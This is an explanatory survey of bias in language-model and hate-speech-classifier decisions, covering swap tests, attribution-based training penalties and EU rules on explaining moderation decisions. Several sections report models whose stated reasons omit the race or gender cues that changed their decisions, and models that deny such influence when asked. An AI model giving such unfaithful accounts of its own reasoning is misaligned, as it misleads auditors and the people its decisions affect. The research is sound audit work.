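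The hidden influence on GPT-4o's answers was mostly caution. The model nearly always answered "undetermined" and cited the ambiguity of the question, but it often picked the man who was asking for help once the researchers removed the information about wealth. Over 30 questions, GPT-3.5 got a higher faithfulness score than GPT-4o (0.75 against 0.56), yet its explanations more often hid social bias. The uncertainty ranges overlap widely, so the scores do not establish which model was more faithful. They also do not distinguish hidden social bias from hidden caution.

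### Hiring decisions that depend on race and gender

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave language models real résumés from information technology, changed the names to suggest a black or white candidate or a man or woman, and asked whether to offer an interview. Every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate, and with simple prompts the gaps in interview rates between groups were close to zero. When the researchers added a company's name, location and description of its culture, gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared, in favour of black and female candidates.

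Asking for reasons changed the models' decisions. When given details about Meta and asked to answer only yes or no, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured black candidates by 6 to 9 points. The gap disappeared when they had to reason first, but came back when the prompt also limited acceptances to the top 10% of candidates. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) similarly found that reasoning made moral judgements more consistent across demographic groups. If a company uses a model without asking for reasons, an auditor who asks for them may therefore see fairer decisions than the company gets.

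Where the gaps remained, Karvonen and Marks searched the models' reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o review it. Neither method found any mention of race or gender as a factor. They then examined Claude 4 Sonnet's built-in reasoning in a setting where it selected black and female candidates for interviews 10 to 11 points more often. The decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender for 63 résumés, and the reasoning did not acknowledge either one in any of these cases.

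Some of those 63 changes may have been due to chance, because language models can give different answers to the same input, as *From Plausible to Actionable* points out. In those cases, a reason that omitted race would have been correct. But chance alone would not produce a 10-point gap in favour of one group, so race or gender must have mattered in many of the 63 cases.

The researchers also removed the bias inside four open models. They used a separate set of invented scenarios to find a direction $u$ in the activations that distinguishes the two groups. They then moved each list of activations $v$ along that direction to the midpoint $b$ between the groups:

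$$v' = v - \big(\langle v, u\rangle - b\big)\,u,$$

where $\langle v, u\rangle$ measures how far $v$ lies along $u$. Doing this for race and gender in every layer reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 points, and usually to less than 1. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by between 0.1 and 3.7 points.

The same edit worked on résumés that revealed race only through a college, such as Morehouse College, where most students are black. The researchers had found the direction without using any colleges, so this is good evidence that the models inferred race from the college, something a reader would not have learned from the models' written reasons.

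### Searching for influences that the reasons leave out

Karvonen and Marks had to choose the cues themselves. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automate the search for cues, much as UNMASK does for ordinary classifiers. One language model reads a few inputs and proposes features that might affect the decision. The system then makes two versions of each input, one with the feature and one without, and collects the decision and reasoning for each.

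A feature counts as a hidden influence if it passes two tests. First, the decision must change significantly more often in one direction than in the other. This guards against chance, since random changes should go both ways equally often. Second, among pairs where the decision changed, no more than 30% of the responses can cite the feature as a reason.

The researchers tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. Claude Sonnet 4 approved 3.7 percentage points more loans when an applicant belonged to a minority religion, but only 12.4% of its responses in the changed pairs cited religion. In one pair, its stated reason for rejecting the first version was the applicant's debt-to-income ratio. It approved the second on the grounds that creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Each reason would seem sensible to someone who saw only that version.

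All the hidden gender influences favoured women, and all the hidden racial influences favoured minorities. To test the system, the researchers told a model to secretly favour certain features. The system detected 85% of these biases.

Grok 4.1 Fast had fewer hidden influences, partly because its responses mentioned demographic features so often. One feature related to race appeared in 67.5% of them, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. But in loan decisions, its responses typically called such features irrelevant. The system counts even a dismissal as a mention, so a model could pass the test if race influenced its decision but its response said otherwise.

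Models can deny that gender influenced a choice even when asked directly. *Do Gender Cues Affect LLM Value Trade-offs?* (Liu, Yu and Liu, 2026) gave seven models dilemmas in which a man and a woman proposed different decisions. Each model chose one and stated whether gender had influenced the choice. Swapping the genders changed between 5.6% and 9.9% of the choices. Four of the models answered "no influence" for at least one of the two versions in 96% to 100% of the cases where the choice changed.

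Two Llama models denied that gender had influenced them in only 5% to 7% of the pairs, because they nearly always answered "indirect influence". That answer is useful as an admission only if they gave it less often when gender had made no difference. A model that always gave it would also have a low rate of denial. Each model also received only one version at a time, so it could not compare its two choices as the researchers did.

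An auditor cannot assume which group a model will favour. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) compared 14 models on paired résumés and found that racial and gender bias had both reversed direction between older and newer models. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) found that five models estimated salaries 1% to 3% higher for men. The male and female résumés also differed in descriptive words such as "decisive" and "empathetic", and this difference explained part of the gap.

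### How much the reasons do reveal

Some models produce a long private text before the visible answer, and this text can be more informative than the answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced a model's answer. In 55.4% of them, the private text mentioned the hint but the visible answer did not, and neither did in 11.8%. Someone who read only the answers would have missed the hint's influence in about two thirds of the cases.

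These figures depend on what counts as an acknowledgement. The study looked for keywords, and a model can mention a hint without admitting to following it. In *Lie to Me* (2026), one automatic judge rated 69.7% of the reasoning faithful, while another method rated 82.6% faithful. A hint is also an explicit part of the question, while race may be present only in a name. Karvonen and Marks found no acknowledgement even in Claude's built-in reasoning.

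The best evidence in favour of written reasons comes from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, in which Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested whether reasons help to predict what a model will do next. They took 7,000 pairs of similar cases from fields such as health and business. A second model saw the first model's answer to one case and predicted its answer to the other, with and without the written reason. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the reason provides:

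$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}.$$

If the reason raises accuracy from 80% to 85%, for example, the result is 0.05/0.20, or 25%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. A model's own reasons also helped more than reasons that other models wrote for the same answers, even when those models were stronger. The reasons therefore contained information about the models that wrote them, but accuracy rose by much less than it could have.

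Between 5% and 15% of the reasons were so misleading that every predicting model got the second case wrong. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and cited a principle of not intervening. When the genders were swapped, it had the car swerve into the men.

Mayne and colleagues found few such cases that involved protected characteristics. In predictions of income, reasons were about 1.4 times as likely to mislead when the two people differed in education, but no more likely when they differed in sex or race. This is consistent with the hiring results, because a reason can mislead by omitting sex only if sex affects the answer, and education probably affected these predictions far more often.

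### The same sentence about seven groups

Wang and Song (2026) combined written reasons with a swap test in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*. They selected the 421 templates in HateCheck that exist for all seven of its groups, of which 325 are hateful and 96 are not. In September 2026 they asked four language models to label each sentence and give a brief reason.

All four did well on HateCheck as a whole. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on hateful and on harmless sentences, was between 0.953 and 0.966. To find differences between groups, the researchers calculated the excess error for each group $g$:

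$$\text{Excess}(g) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\big(e_{t,g} - \bar{e}_{t,\text{others}}\big),$$

where $n$ is the number of templates, $e_{t,g}$ is 1 if the model gets template $t$ wrong for group $g$ and 0 if it gets it right, and $\bar{e}_{t,\text{others}}$ is the average of these values for the other six groups. If a model misses a hateful template only for women, that template adds 1 to the sum for women. If it also misses the version about immigrants, the template adds 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83. A template that it misses for all seven groups adds nothing, so sentences that are simply difficult do not affect the result.

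The table shows the excess error for women on hateful templates. The last column gives the number of templates where the model missed the version about women but recognised the same statement about other groups, and where its reasons also differed in a way explained below.

| Model | Balanced accuracy | Excess misses, women (percentage points) | Templates with contrasting reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
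| DeepSeek Flash | 0.966 | 4.4 | 9 of 16 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.965 | 1.6 | 4 of 6 |
| Hy4 Preview | 0.959 | 8.3 | 22 of 30 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 0.953 | 0.6 | 0 of 2 |

Hy4 also missed more hateful statements about immigrants, by 2.9 points. Overall, changing the group changed Hy4's label on 10.5% of the hateful templates and DeepSeek's on 6.2%. Hy4's errors are unlikely to be random, because when it missed a sentence, it tended to miss the misspelled copies too (a correlation of 0.55). One of the BERT classifiers that Röttger and colleagues tested had the same weakness with women, so the weakness has persisted despite a large change in technology. However, all four models come from Chinese companies, and the study does not show whether models from elsewhere share the weakness.

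The researchers used search patterns to classify the reasons. They counted a template as contrasting if the reason given for the missed sentence described it as personal or not aimed at a group, while at least one reason given for another group mentioned protected status. For example, Hy4 labelled "I really can't stand women like you" harmless, writing that it expressed "personal dislike toward a specific individual based on gender". It labelled the version about trans people hateful, writing that it showed "strong aversion toward transgender individuals as a group".

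To test whether the models did not know that women were a protected group, Wang and Song added HateCheck's definition of hate speech, which lists sex among the protected characteristics, to the prompt. Hy4's excess for women fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points and DeepSeek's from 4.4 to 2.6, though neither change was statistically significant. The definition may have helped slightly, but it did not close the gap, and 20 of Hy4's 27 remaining misses still had a reason of the same kind.

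The gaps in false positives, by contrast, came mostly from differences in which sentences HateCheck includes for each group. On all of HateCheck's harmless sentences, GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of those about black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. Eight of its 13 errors about black people were on reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes only for some groups. On the 96 harmless templates that all groups share, the excess fell to 3.6 points, or only three or four sentences. Most other gaps in false positives also disappeared. Wrongly flagging reclaimed slurs still harms the people who use them, but it does not show that a model treats the same sentence differently for different groups.

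### What a pair of reasons can show

Wang and Song treat each reason as part of the output, which an auditor can compare across groups just like the label. They do not assume that the reasons describe what the models computed. The sentences differ only in the name of the group, so a consistent difference in the reasons must come from that name. However the name produces this difference, a moderator who reads these reasons will see abuse of women described as a personal matter and the same abuse of trans people described as hate speech.

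It is important to control the rest of the text because a reason can repeat wording from the input. The models in Keita and colleagues' study described women with more words for warmth and fewer for agency, but this difference largely reflected the adjectives that the researchers had put in the résumés.

A pair of reasons is weaker evidence about why the label changed. Once a model has labelled a sentence harmless, the obvious justification is that the sentence does not target a group, so the reasons might contrast even if something else caused the label. *Explain the Flag* (2026) reports a similar effect in a system that explains hate speech decisions. When the system misclassified a text, its explanations tended to add details that justified the mistake, and could still be fluent.

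Other results from the HateCheck experiment suggest that the models did not consistently follow the rule they stated in their reasons. HateCheck counts abuse of individuals, or of targets that are not protected groups, as harmless, but all four models labelled 24 such sentences hateful, including "She should be killed." Yet GLM labelled a threat to murder "that woman" harmless, and one reason it gave was that the threat targeted an individual. If GLM really followed that rule, it should have labelled "She should be killed" harmless too.

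In another case, an experiment supported the stated reason. The added definition does not list immigrants. With it in the prompt, Hy4's excess misses for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. Hy4 missed 13 sentences that it had previously recognised, explaining that "immigrants are not listed among the protected groups in the provided definition". The researchers changed only the definition, so it very probably caused these errors. Paired reasons are therefore most useful as a source of hypotheses that an auditor can test by changing the prompt or the post.

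### Language models as judges of bias

An auditor could also ask a language model to judge whether a model's prediction is biased. Wang and colleagues tried this with 4,000 predictions that Qwen3-4B made about comments mentioning race. They used two judges, Qwen3-4B itself and the much larger GPT-OSS-120B. In one test, the judge decided whether each prediction relied on bias or stereotypes. In the other, it picked the five words that best explained the prediction, and the researchers counted the prediction as biased if an identity term was among them.

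If a judge is reliable, the predictions it flags should have higher individual unfairness, meaning their probabilities change more when the race is swapped. The table compares the judges with the earlier split by gradient scores, where the upper half counts as flagged. The last column shows the flagged predictions' share of all measured unfairness, calculated from the other figures.

| Method | Flagged | Average unfairness, flagged | Average unfairness, not flagged | Share of unfairness flagged |
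|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, decision | 86 | 0.065 | 2.59 | under 0.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, five words | 2,063 | 3.55 | 1.49 | 72% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, decision | 399 | 4.42 | 2.35 | 17% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, five words | 2,153 | 3.33 | 1.65 | 70% |
| Gradient (L2 norm) | 2,000 | 5.02 | 0.09 | 98% |

Qwen3-4B's direct decisions were worse than flagging at random, since the 86 predictions it flagged as biased were much less unfair than the rest. All 86 were predictions that a comment was toxic. GPT-OSS-120B did better, but the predictions it passed as unbiased still contained most of the unfairness. Both judges did better when asked for five words, but they still flagged about half the predictions to find about 70% of the unfairness. Flagging the same number with the gradient found nearly all of it.

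This difference arises partly because the methods measure different things. A judge sees only the comment and the label, and may reasonably call a correct label unbiased even if swapping the race would move the probability by a few points. The gradient is computed inside the model and directly reflects how easily that probability moves. A larger judge would still have to infer the bias from a comment and a label that may look reasonable.

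## Training a model not to use identity terms, and checking the result

A developer who finds that a classifier relies on identity terms can try to repair it. UNMASK retrains the classifier on balanced examples, and SHIFT sets internal features to zero. The developer can also include the explanation in training, so that a high score for an identity term counts as an error.

### Turning an explanation into a penalty

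Training adjusts a model's internal numbers to make a quantity called the loss as small as possible. Normally the loss measures only how far the outputs are from the labels. To discourage reliance on identity terms, the developer adds a penalty:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha\, L_{\text{penalty}}, \qquad L_{\text{penalty}} = \sum_{i \in T} a_i^2,$$

where $T$ is the set of identity terms in the post and $a_i$ is the attribution score of term $i$. Squaring the scores penalises a term whether it raises or lowers the output. The number $\alpha$ sets how much the penalty counts compared with getting the label right.

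The invented classifier gave the post about the Muslim neighbour's soup a toxicity score of 0.62, and "Muslim" had an occlusion score of 0.44. The usual task loss for a harmless post with that toxicity score is $-\ln(1-0.62)$, or about 0.97, and the penalty is $0.44^2$, or about 0.19. If $\alpha$ is 0.01, the penalty adds only 0.002 to the loss and will hardly affect training. If $\alpha$ is 100, it adds 19, and training will push the occlusion score for "Muslim" towards zero even if the classifier becomes much less accurate.

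Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020) applied this approach to BERT in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*. They credit Liu and Avci, among others, with similar earlier penalties, but those relied on attribution methods that were too slow or did not work with BERT. Their penalty uses sampling and occlusion (SOC), a variant of occlusion. SOC replaces the words next to the identity term with other plausible words, hides the term, and averages the change in the output over many replacements. The score therefore measures the term's contribution regardless of the words around it, so a classifier can have a low score for "Muslims" and still respond to the word when it appears with a particular insult.

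They trained BERT on posts from Gab, a social network with a lot of hate speech, and penalised the model for relying on 25 identity terms. To count false alarms, they used 12,500 *New York Times* articles that contained the same terms and were presumably free of hate speech, apart from quotations. They also tried deleting the 25 terms from every text. The table gives averages over ten runs. Precision is the share of flagged posts that are hateful, and recall is the share of hateful posts that the classifier flags.

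| Version of BERT | Precision, Gab (%) | Recall, Gab (%) | F1, Gab | News articles not flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 69.9 | 66.8 | 67.9 | 77.8 |
| Identity terms deleted | 67.6 | 60.1 | 63.4 | 89.8 |
| Plain occlusion penalty, $\alpha$ = 0.1 | 60.6 | 69.7 | 64.1 | 89.4 |
| SOC penalty, $\alpha$ = 0.1 | 70.2 | 69.0 | 69.5 | 83.2 |
| SOC penalty, $\alpha$ = 1.0 | 64.3 | 69.4 | 66.7 | 90.1 |

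As the last two rows show, the weaker SOC penalty led the classifier to wrongly flag fewer news articles and do slightly better on Gab. The stronger penalty reduced these false alarms further but lowered precision on Gab by about six points.

The penalty also changed which words mattered most. "Muslim" fell 1,855 places in the ranking of words by average score, and "poisoned" and "blamed" rose into the top twenty. Kennedy and colleagues take this as a sign that the classifier had learned from the context around identity terms. But "alive", "ought" and "stayed" also entered the top twenty, which are not obviously evidence of hatred. Suppressing one set of spurious cues may have led the classifier to rely on others.

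Later tests of the same penalty gave mixed results. Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick (2021), in *Reproducibility Report*, reran the experiments and got lower figures on Gab, though the weaker SOC penalty still raised both F1 and accuracy on news articles by about four points. On posts from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, the stronger penalty raised accuracy on news from 92.3% to 95.4% in the original study but lowered it from 91.9% to 90.9% in the rerun. These differences are about as large as the variation between runs, so the benefit on Stormfront is doubtful.

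In *Power of Explanations*, Cai, Wunder and colleagues (2022) applied the weaker penalty to the same 25 terms on a different split of the Gab posts. The penalty lowered precision from 41.5% to 37.9% and recall from 59.2% to 55.8%. The researchers suspect that penalising a fixed list throughout training kept the model from finding a better solution.

Their alternative builds the list automatically. During the first third of training, it selects words that often occur in posts the classifier wrongly flags and that have a high SOC score. It applies the penalty in the second third and removes it in the last. The resulting list shared 12 words with the handwritten one and added others that people had overlooked, such as "immigrant" and "communist". It also included "terrorist" and "nazi", which can be genuine evidence of abuse, and left out "transgender", "woman" and "women". Because the method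 uses only wrongly flagged posts, it misses words that the classifier shouldn't rely on but that mostly lead it to the right answer.

An incomplete list may matter less because BERT represents related words by similar numbers, so a penalty on one can affect the others. When Cai and colleagues penalised the words on the automatic list, the scores of "homosexual" and "transgender" also fell by more than half, although neither was on the list. This helps when the related word is another identity term, but it could also reduce the model's reliance on a related word that is genuine evidence.

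### Rewarding the right words instead

A developer can also do the reverse and train a model to use words that people have marked as evidence. Ghaeini, Fern and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency Learning*, used the penalty

$$L_{\text{penalty}} = \sum_{i \in E} \max(0, -a_i),$$

where $E$ is the set of marked words and $a_i$ is the sum of the gradients for word $i$. The penalty is zero if every marked word counts in favour of the correct label, and grows if any of them counts against it. Earlier work by Ross and colleagues had penalised parts of the input that people marked as irrelevant. Ghaeini and colleagues argue that this is unrealistic for text, because people can rarely say that a word is completely irrelevant but can easily point to words that support a label.

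One of their tasks was to decide whether a sentence reported an event, with words such as "attack" or "trial" marked as evidence. In one collection of sentences, the penalty raised the share of marked words with a positive score from 61.6% to 99.3%, and accuracy from 74.4% to 76.9%. The researchers then deleted the marked words to test whether the model depended on them. The share of events it recognised fell from 77.5% to 52.2% with ordinary training, a relative drop of 32.6%, and from 76.1% to 45.0% with the penalty, a relative drop of 40.9%. The penalty therefore made the model depend more on the marked words, but it changed the model's behaviour much less than it changed the words' scores.

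*Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection with Moral Rationales* (Vargas, Trager and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to 7,000 Brazilian Instagram comments. Experts marked the words that expressed a moral judgement, for example about harm or betrayal, and the penalty measured how far the model's attention was from those words. With a Portuguese version of BERT, the overlap between attention and the marked words rose from 0.85 to 0.90 (1 is perfect), and accuracy rose from 90.3% to 91.1%.

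Fairness did not improve, and all three measures of it fell slightly. The largest drop, from 0.937 to 0.920, was in the probability that a hateful comment mentioning a group gets a higher score than a harmless comment that mentions none. The other two measures fell by less than 0.01. Vargas and colleagues describe fairness as stable, which is reasonable because the test set had only about 700 comments. Hiding the words that the explanations scored highest also changed the model's output slightly less than before. The explanations had become more like people's reasons, but there is no sign that the model relied more on the words they highlighted.

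A model trained with words marked as evidence can still rely on other words. If the experts mark "disgusting" in a comment about Muslims, the model can learn to use that word and still treat "Muslims" as a sign of hatred. A developer mainly concerned about an identity term therefore has more reason to penalise the model's use of that term directly.

### Which kinds of unfairness improved

Wang and colleagues tested the direct penalty on BERT and RoBERTa with a range of attribution methods. They penalised the average size of the scores for the identity terms in a comment, rather than the sum of the squared scores. They left out DeepLift, DecompX and KernelSHAP because training involves calculating how a small change in the model would change each score, which is difficult with those methods.

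For most methods they tried five values of $\alpha$, from 0.01 to 100. (Occlusion was so sensitive to the penalty that they tried only values up to 0.01.) To choose among them, they combined accuracy $A$ and fairness $F$, which is 100 minus the unfairness, in a harmonic mean:

$$H = \frac{2AF}{A+F}.$$

Both numbers have to be high for $H$ to be high. They calculated $H$ on a validation set, comments kept separate from the training and test data, and chose the value of $\alpha$ with the best result. They did this separately for individual unfairness and for the gaps between groups in accuracy, false positives and false negatives. The best results on these four measures can therefore come from four different models, but a platform would have to choose one.

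The methods most consistently reduced the false negative gap, which shows whether a classifier misses more toxic comments about one group than about another. This gap fell substantially for race, gender and religion. The accuracy gap also fell considerably for gender, as did individual unfairness for race. For religion, all three gaps between groups fell. Most methods reduced accuracy little or not at all, and one gradient penalty increased it for gender. Wang and colleagues recommend gradient times input with the L2 norm, or attention, for the best overall balance.

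Not every measure improved. The table shows the results of using integrated gradients to reduce racial bias in BERT. The L1 penalty adds up the absolute values of a word's hundreds of scores, and the L2 penalty uses their L2 norm. With two groups, each gap is the difference between them.

| Measure (percentage points) | No penalty | L1 penalty | L2 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in accuracy | 1.63 | 3.34 | 3.42 |
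| Gap in false positives | 1.04 | 3.34 | 3.67 |
| Gap in false negatives | 8.85 | 2.14 | 3.42 |
| Individual unfairness | 3.64 | 2.98 | 2.90 |

(Each penalty column contains the same figure twice, which may be a copying error.)

Accuracy fell from 79.0% by 0.4 to 1.3 points. The false negative gap shrank by more than half, but the other two gaps grew. Those two were small to begin with, and with 2,000 test comments per group, chance alone could produce a gap of one or two points. Even so, these results give a developer worried about wrongly flagged posts no reason to prefer the retrained models.

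The result depended only slightly on having a complete list of words. When Wang and colleagues penalised only the five pronouns from their earlier test of an incomplete list, the penalty reduced gender bias slightly less and preserved accuracy slightly better than with the full list. Neither experiment covered proxies.

An earlier study, *You Shouldn't Trust Me* (2020), was much less encouraging. Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues took networks that made predictions from tables of personal data, for example about income or credit, and retrained them to reduce the importance of sensitive features such as gender, race and age. The importance scores became negligible under six attribution methods, and accuracy changed little. But unfairness rose for some features, fell for others and stayed about the same for the rest, with no consistent pattern across three measures of group fairness. The retrained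 networks were also more accurate than networks that had no access to the sensitive feature, which suggests that many of them still used it.

Wang and colleagues think their results are better because they chose the penalty's strength by fairness as well as accuracy, while Dimanov and colleagues considered only accuracy. This is plausible, because a penalty that can raise or lower unfairness will look better if the developer keeps the models in which unfairness fell. But the studies also used different data. A table may list someone as a husband or wife, which reveals their gender however little weight the model gives to the gender column. The results for integrated gradients also somewhat resemble the mixed pattern in the earlier study, since two gaps shrank or grew depending on the measure of error. The penalty is best seen as a way to generate candidate models, which the developer then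 has to test for fairness.

Combining the penalty with changes to the training data reduced individual unfairness further. For race, it was about 1.5 points with a penalty on gradient times input, about 0.5 with training on copies of each comment with the groups swapped, and 0.001 with both. A result this close to zero needs checking against accuracy, because a model that gives every comment the same probability also has an individual unfairness of zero.

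### Whether low scores still mean low reliance

After training lowers the attribution scores of identity terms, a low score could mean either that the classifier relies on them less or that the attribution method no longer detects the reliance. For instance, a network can give a word less attention and still use it.

Wang and colleagues therefore repeated their bias check on the BERT models they had retrained to reduce racial bias, again measuring the correlation between the scores of identity terms and individual unfairness. Occlusion and most L2 methods detected the more unfair predictions about as well as in the original model, and sometimes better. Attention became much less useful, especially when the penalty had used attention. Integrated gradients also became less useful after a gradient-based penalty. The plain mean of the gradient, already almost useless in the original model, changed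 little.

This is good news for occlusion and the L2 norm, but the correlation does not depend on the scale of the scores. If a penalty divided every score by 100 and left individual unfairness unchanged, the correlation would stay the same. An auditor who examined the posts with the highest scores would still find the most unfair predictions, but one who passed every post with a score below 0.1 would probably find nothing wrong.

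The two studies are therefore compatible. Dimanov and colleagues found that small scores did not guarantee fairness, while Wang and colleagues found that the scores from some methods still ranked predictions usefully within one model. Neither result justifies reporting a lower average score after retraining as a reduction in bias.

A developer should check a retrained model with an attribution method that was not used in its training, preferably one that works in a different way. If the training penalized attention, for example, occlusion would be a sensible choice. Integrated gradients would be a poor choice after any gradient-based penalty, even one that used a different gradient method.

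The developer should also test the model's behaviour directly by swapping and deleting identity terms, including some that were not on the training list. The developer also needs to measure error rates on real posts about each group. Behavioural tests matter even more because developers can also make explanations misleading on purpose.

### Missing abuse once the group's name is ignored

A classifier that ignores identity terms will flag fewer friendly posts about Muslims as hateful, but it may also miss attacks on them. Kennedy and colleagues stress that a model should learn which contexts make these terms hateful rather than ignore them. When they deleted the terms from the Gab posts, recall fell from 66.8% to 60.1%, which means the classifier missed about 25 more of the 372 hateful posts in the test set.

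In a sentence such as "I hate women", the identity term is part of the genuine evidence. A strong penalty on plain occlusion pushes the classifier to give the sentence the same score with and without that word, so it has to flag both versions or neither. Kennedy and colleagues' results fit this account. Their plain occlusion penalty did not reduce recall, but precision fell by nine points, which means that wrongly flagged harmless Gab posts rose from roughly 110 to 170.

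The SOC penalty reduces this conflict by leaving the classifier free to use combinations of words. Cai and colleagues instead tried multiplying the penalty for each post by the size of the classifier's error. If the classifier correctly gives a hateful post a high score, the penalty almost disappears, however much the identity term contributed.

Even so, their final model missed more abuse than the one with ordinary training. Recall fell from 59.2% to 52.5%, which means it missed about 17 more of the 264 hateful posts. But it wrongly flagged about 48 fewer of the 2,491 harmless posts, and overall accuracy rose by about one percentage point. The penalised words included "terrorist" and "nazi", which may explain some of the lost recall. Accuracy counts both kinds of error equally, but whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed attack does compared with a wrongly removed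 post.

Some common measures cannot reveal this problem. A classifier that flags nothing would get a perfect score on the *New York Times* articles, because none of them should be flagged. A smaller gap in false negative rates can also be misleading. Suppose a classifier misses 20% of toxic comments about black people and 11% of those about white people, and after retraining it misses 25% of both. The gap has fallen from nine points to zero, but the classifier now misses more toxic comments about both groups. A developer should therefore check each group's false negative rate as well as the gap, and include hateful sentences, such as those in HateCheck, in the swap test.

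## The legal duty to explain automated content decisions

In the European Union, a platform must give reasons to the people whose posts it removes, but it does not have to show them the results of any bias tests on its classifier. Most of the rules are in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), which has applied in full since 17 February 2024. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs the use of information about people, and the AI Act also give people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions.

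| Provision | Who must explain | To whom | What they must explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, Article 17 | Services that store users' content | The person whose content or account they restrict | The rule, why the content breaks it, any use of automation, how to appeal |
| Digital Services Act, Article 15 | Online intermediaries, except small ones | The public, once a year | What automated tools are for, and how accurate they are |
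| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The organisation that decides how to use the data | The person the data is about | The logic of a significant automated decision |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The organisation using a high-risk system | The person affected | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |

### What the Digital Services Act requires

Article 17 applies when a service removes a post, makes it less visible, stops payments for it or suspends an account. The service must then send the user a statement of reasons that covers:

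- what it has done and, where relevant, for how long and in which countries
- the facts and circumstances it relied on, including whether it acted on someone's report or on its own initiative
- whether it used automated means to find the content or to make the decision
- which law or which of its own terms the content breaks, and why
- how the user can challenge the decision.

The statement must be "as precise and specific as reasonably possible". The service does not have to send one if it has no contact details for the user, if the content is deceptive bulk advertising, or if a public authority ordered the removal.

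Under Article 16, someone who reported a post gets a separate notice of the decision, and this notice must also mention any use of automation. The group that a post mentions gets no notice, even if a classifier wrongly removes a large share of the posts about that group.

Article 15 requires yearly public reports on moderation. For automated tools, the reports must include their purposes, safeguards and "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error". Article 15 does not require separate error rates for posts about different groups, so one overall figure seems to be enough. Such a figure can hide much lower accuracy for one group, as it would have for the toxicity classifier that Ravuru and Srivastava tested.

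Article 20 gives users of online platforms at least six months to complain about a decision, free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise the decisions on these complaints. Software can contribute to them, but the platform must not make them "solely on the basis of automated means". The Act has no such rule for the original decision, so a classifier can remove a post that no moderator has read. Users who are still dissatisfied can go to an independent dispute body under Article 21, but its decisions are not binding. Small companies are exempt from Articles 15, 20 and 21, but not from Article 17.

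### Many successful appeals, but few specific reasons

According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users appealed 165 million decisions through platforms' own complaint systems in the Act's first two years. Platforms reversed 30% of these, or almost 50 million. In the first half of 2025, independent dispute bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed.

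These percentages show that users can often get a decision reversed without knowing how the software works. They are not error rates for all moderation, because people are more likely to appeal when they think the platform is wrong. They also combine decisions by software with decisions by people, and are not broken down by the groups the posts mentioned.

People who report content and want it removed seem to have less success. Arimont (2026), in *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)*, cites an investigation by HateAid, which tested how large platforms handle reports of illegal content. Internal complaints about a platform's refusal to act succeeded in 24% of cases in 2024, but in only 7.2% in 2025. Arimont, a member of the European Parliament, asked the Commission how it enforces the ban on fully automated complaint decisions.

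Platforms must also send their statements of reasons, without personal data, to a public database. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (Ranucci, Leijten and Graus, 2026) reports an estimate that more than 99.8% of these statements cite the platform's own terms instead of a law. The Commission's figure for the first half of 2025 is 99%. A statement that cites the terms can still be specific, since they may contain a detailed rule on hate speech. But the database requires only a broad category for each decision, and a platform that chooses "other violation of provider's terms and conditions", one of the 17 categories, does not have to specify which rule the user broke.

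Ranucci and colleagues point out that breaching any specific rule also breaches the terms, so a platform that removes a hateful post can correctly choose either the category for harmful speech or the catch-all. They also had GPT-4.1 match the terms of 31 services to the categories, and 21.4% of the matches were to the catch-all. This evidence is weaker because only about 30% of the model's matches agreed with a human annotator's.

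The written explanations add little. Ranucci and colleagues cite earlier studies that found these texts are often formulaic and machine-generated, and that nearly half of the platforms examined gave no meaningful information beyond the required category. In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) examined one statement from each of 25 platforms. In 18, no written text explained why the content broke the rule, and a stricter reading raises the count to 24. The sample is small, and a language model did the first coding, which Brandes then checked. Users may also receive more information than the database contains. It has no field for how to appeal, for example, although Article 17 requires platforms to tell users this.

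Article 17 requires platforms to explain why the content breaks the rule, so a platform that gives the user only a category has probably not complied. But the Act sets no benchmark for "precise and specific", which leaves platforms to decide how much detail to give.

### The right to an explanation under data protection law

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. When an organisation makes such a decision, Article 15(1)(h) entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

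Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this amounts to a right to an explanation, because the word "explanation" appears only in the regulation's introductory recitals. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) settled the question. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as too poor. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. The information it sent her suggested that her credit was very good, despite the refusal.

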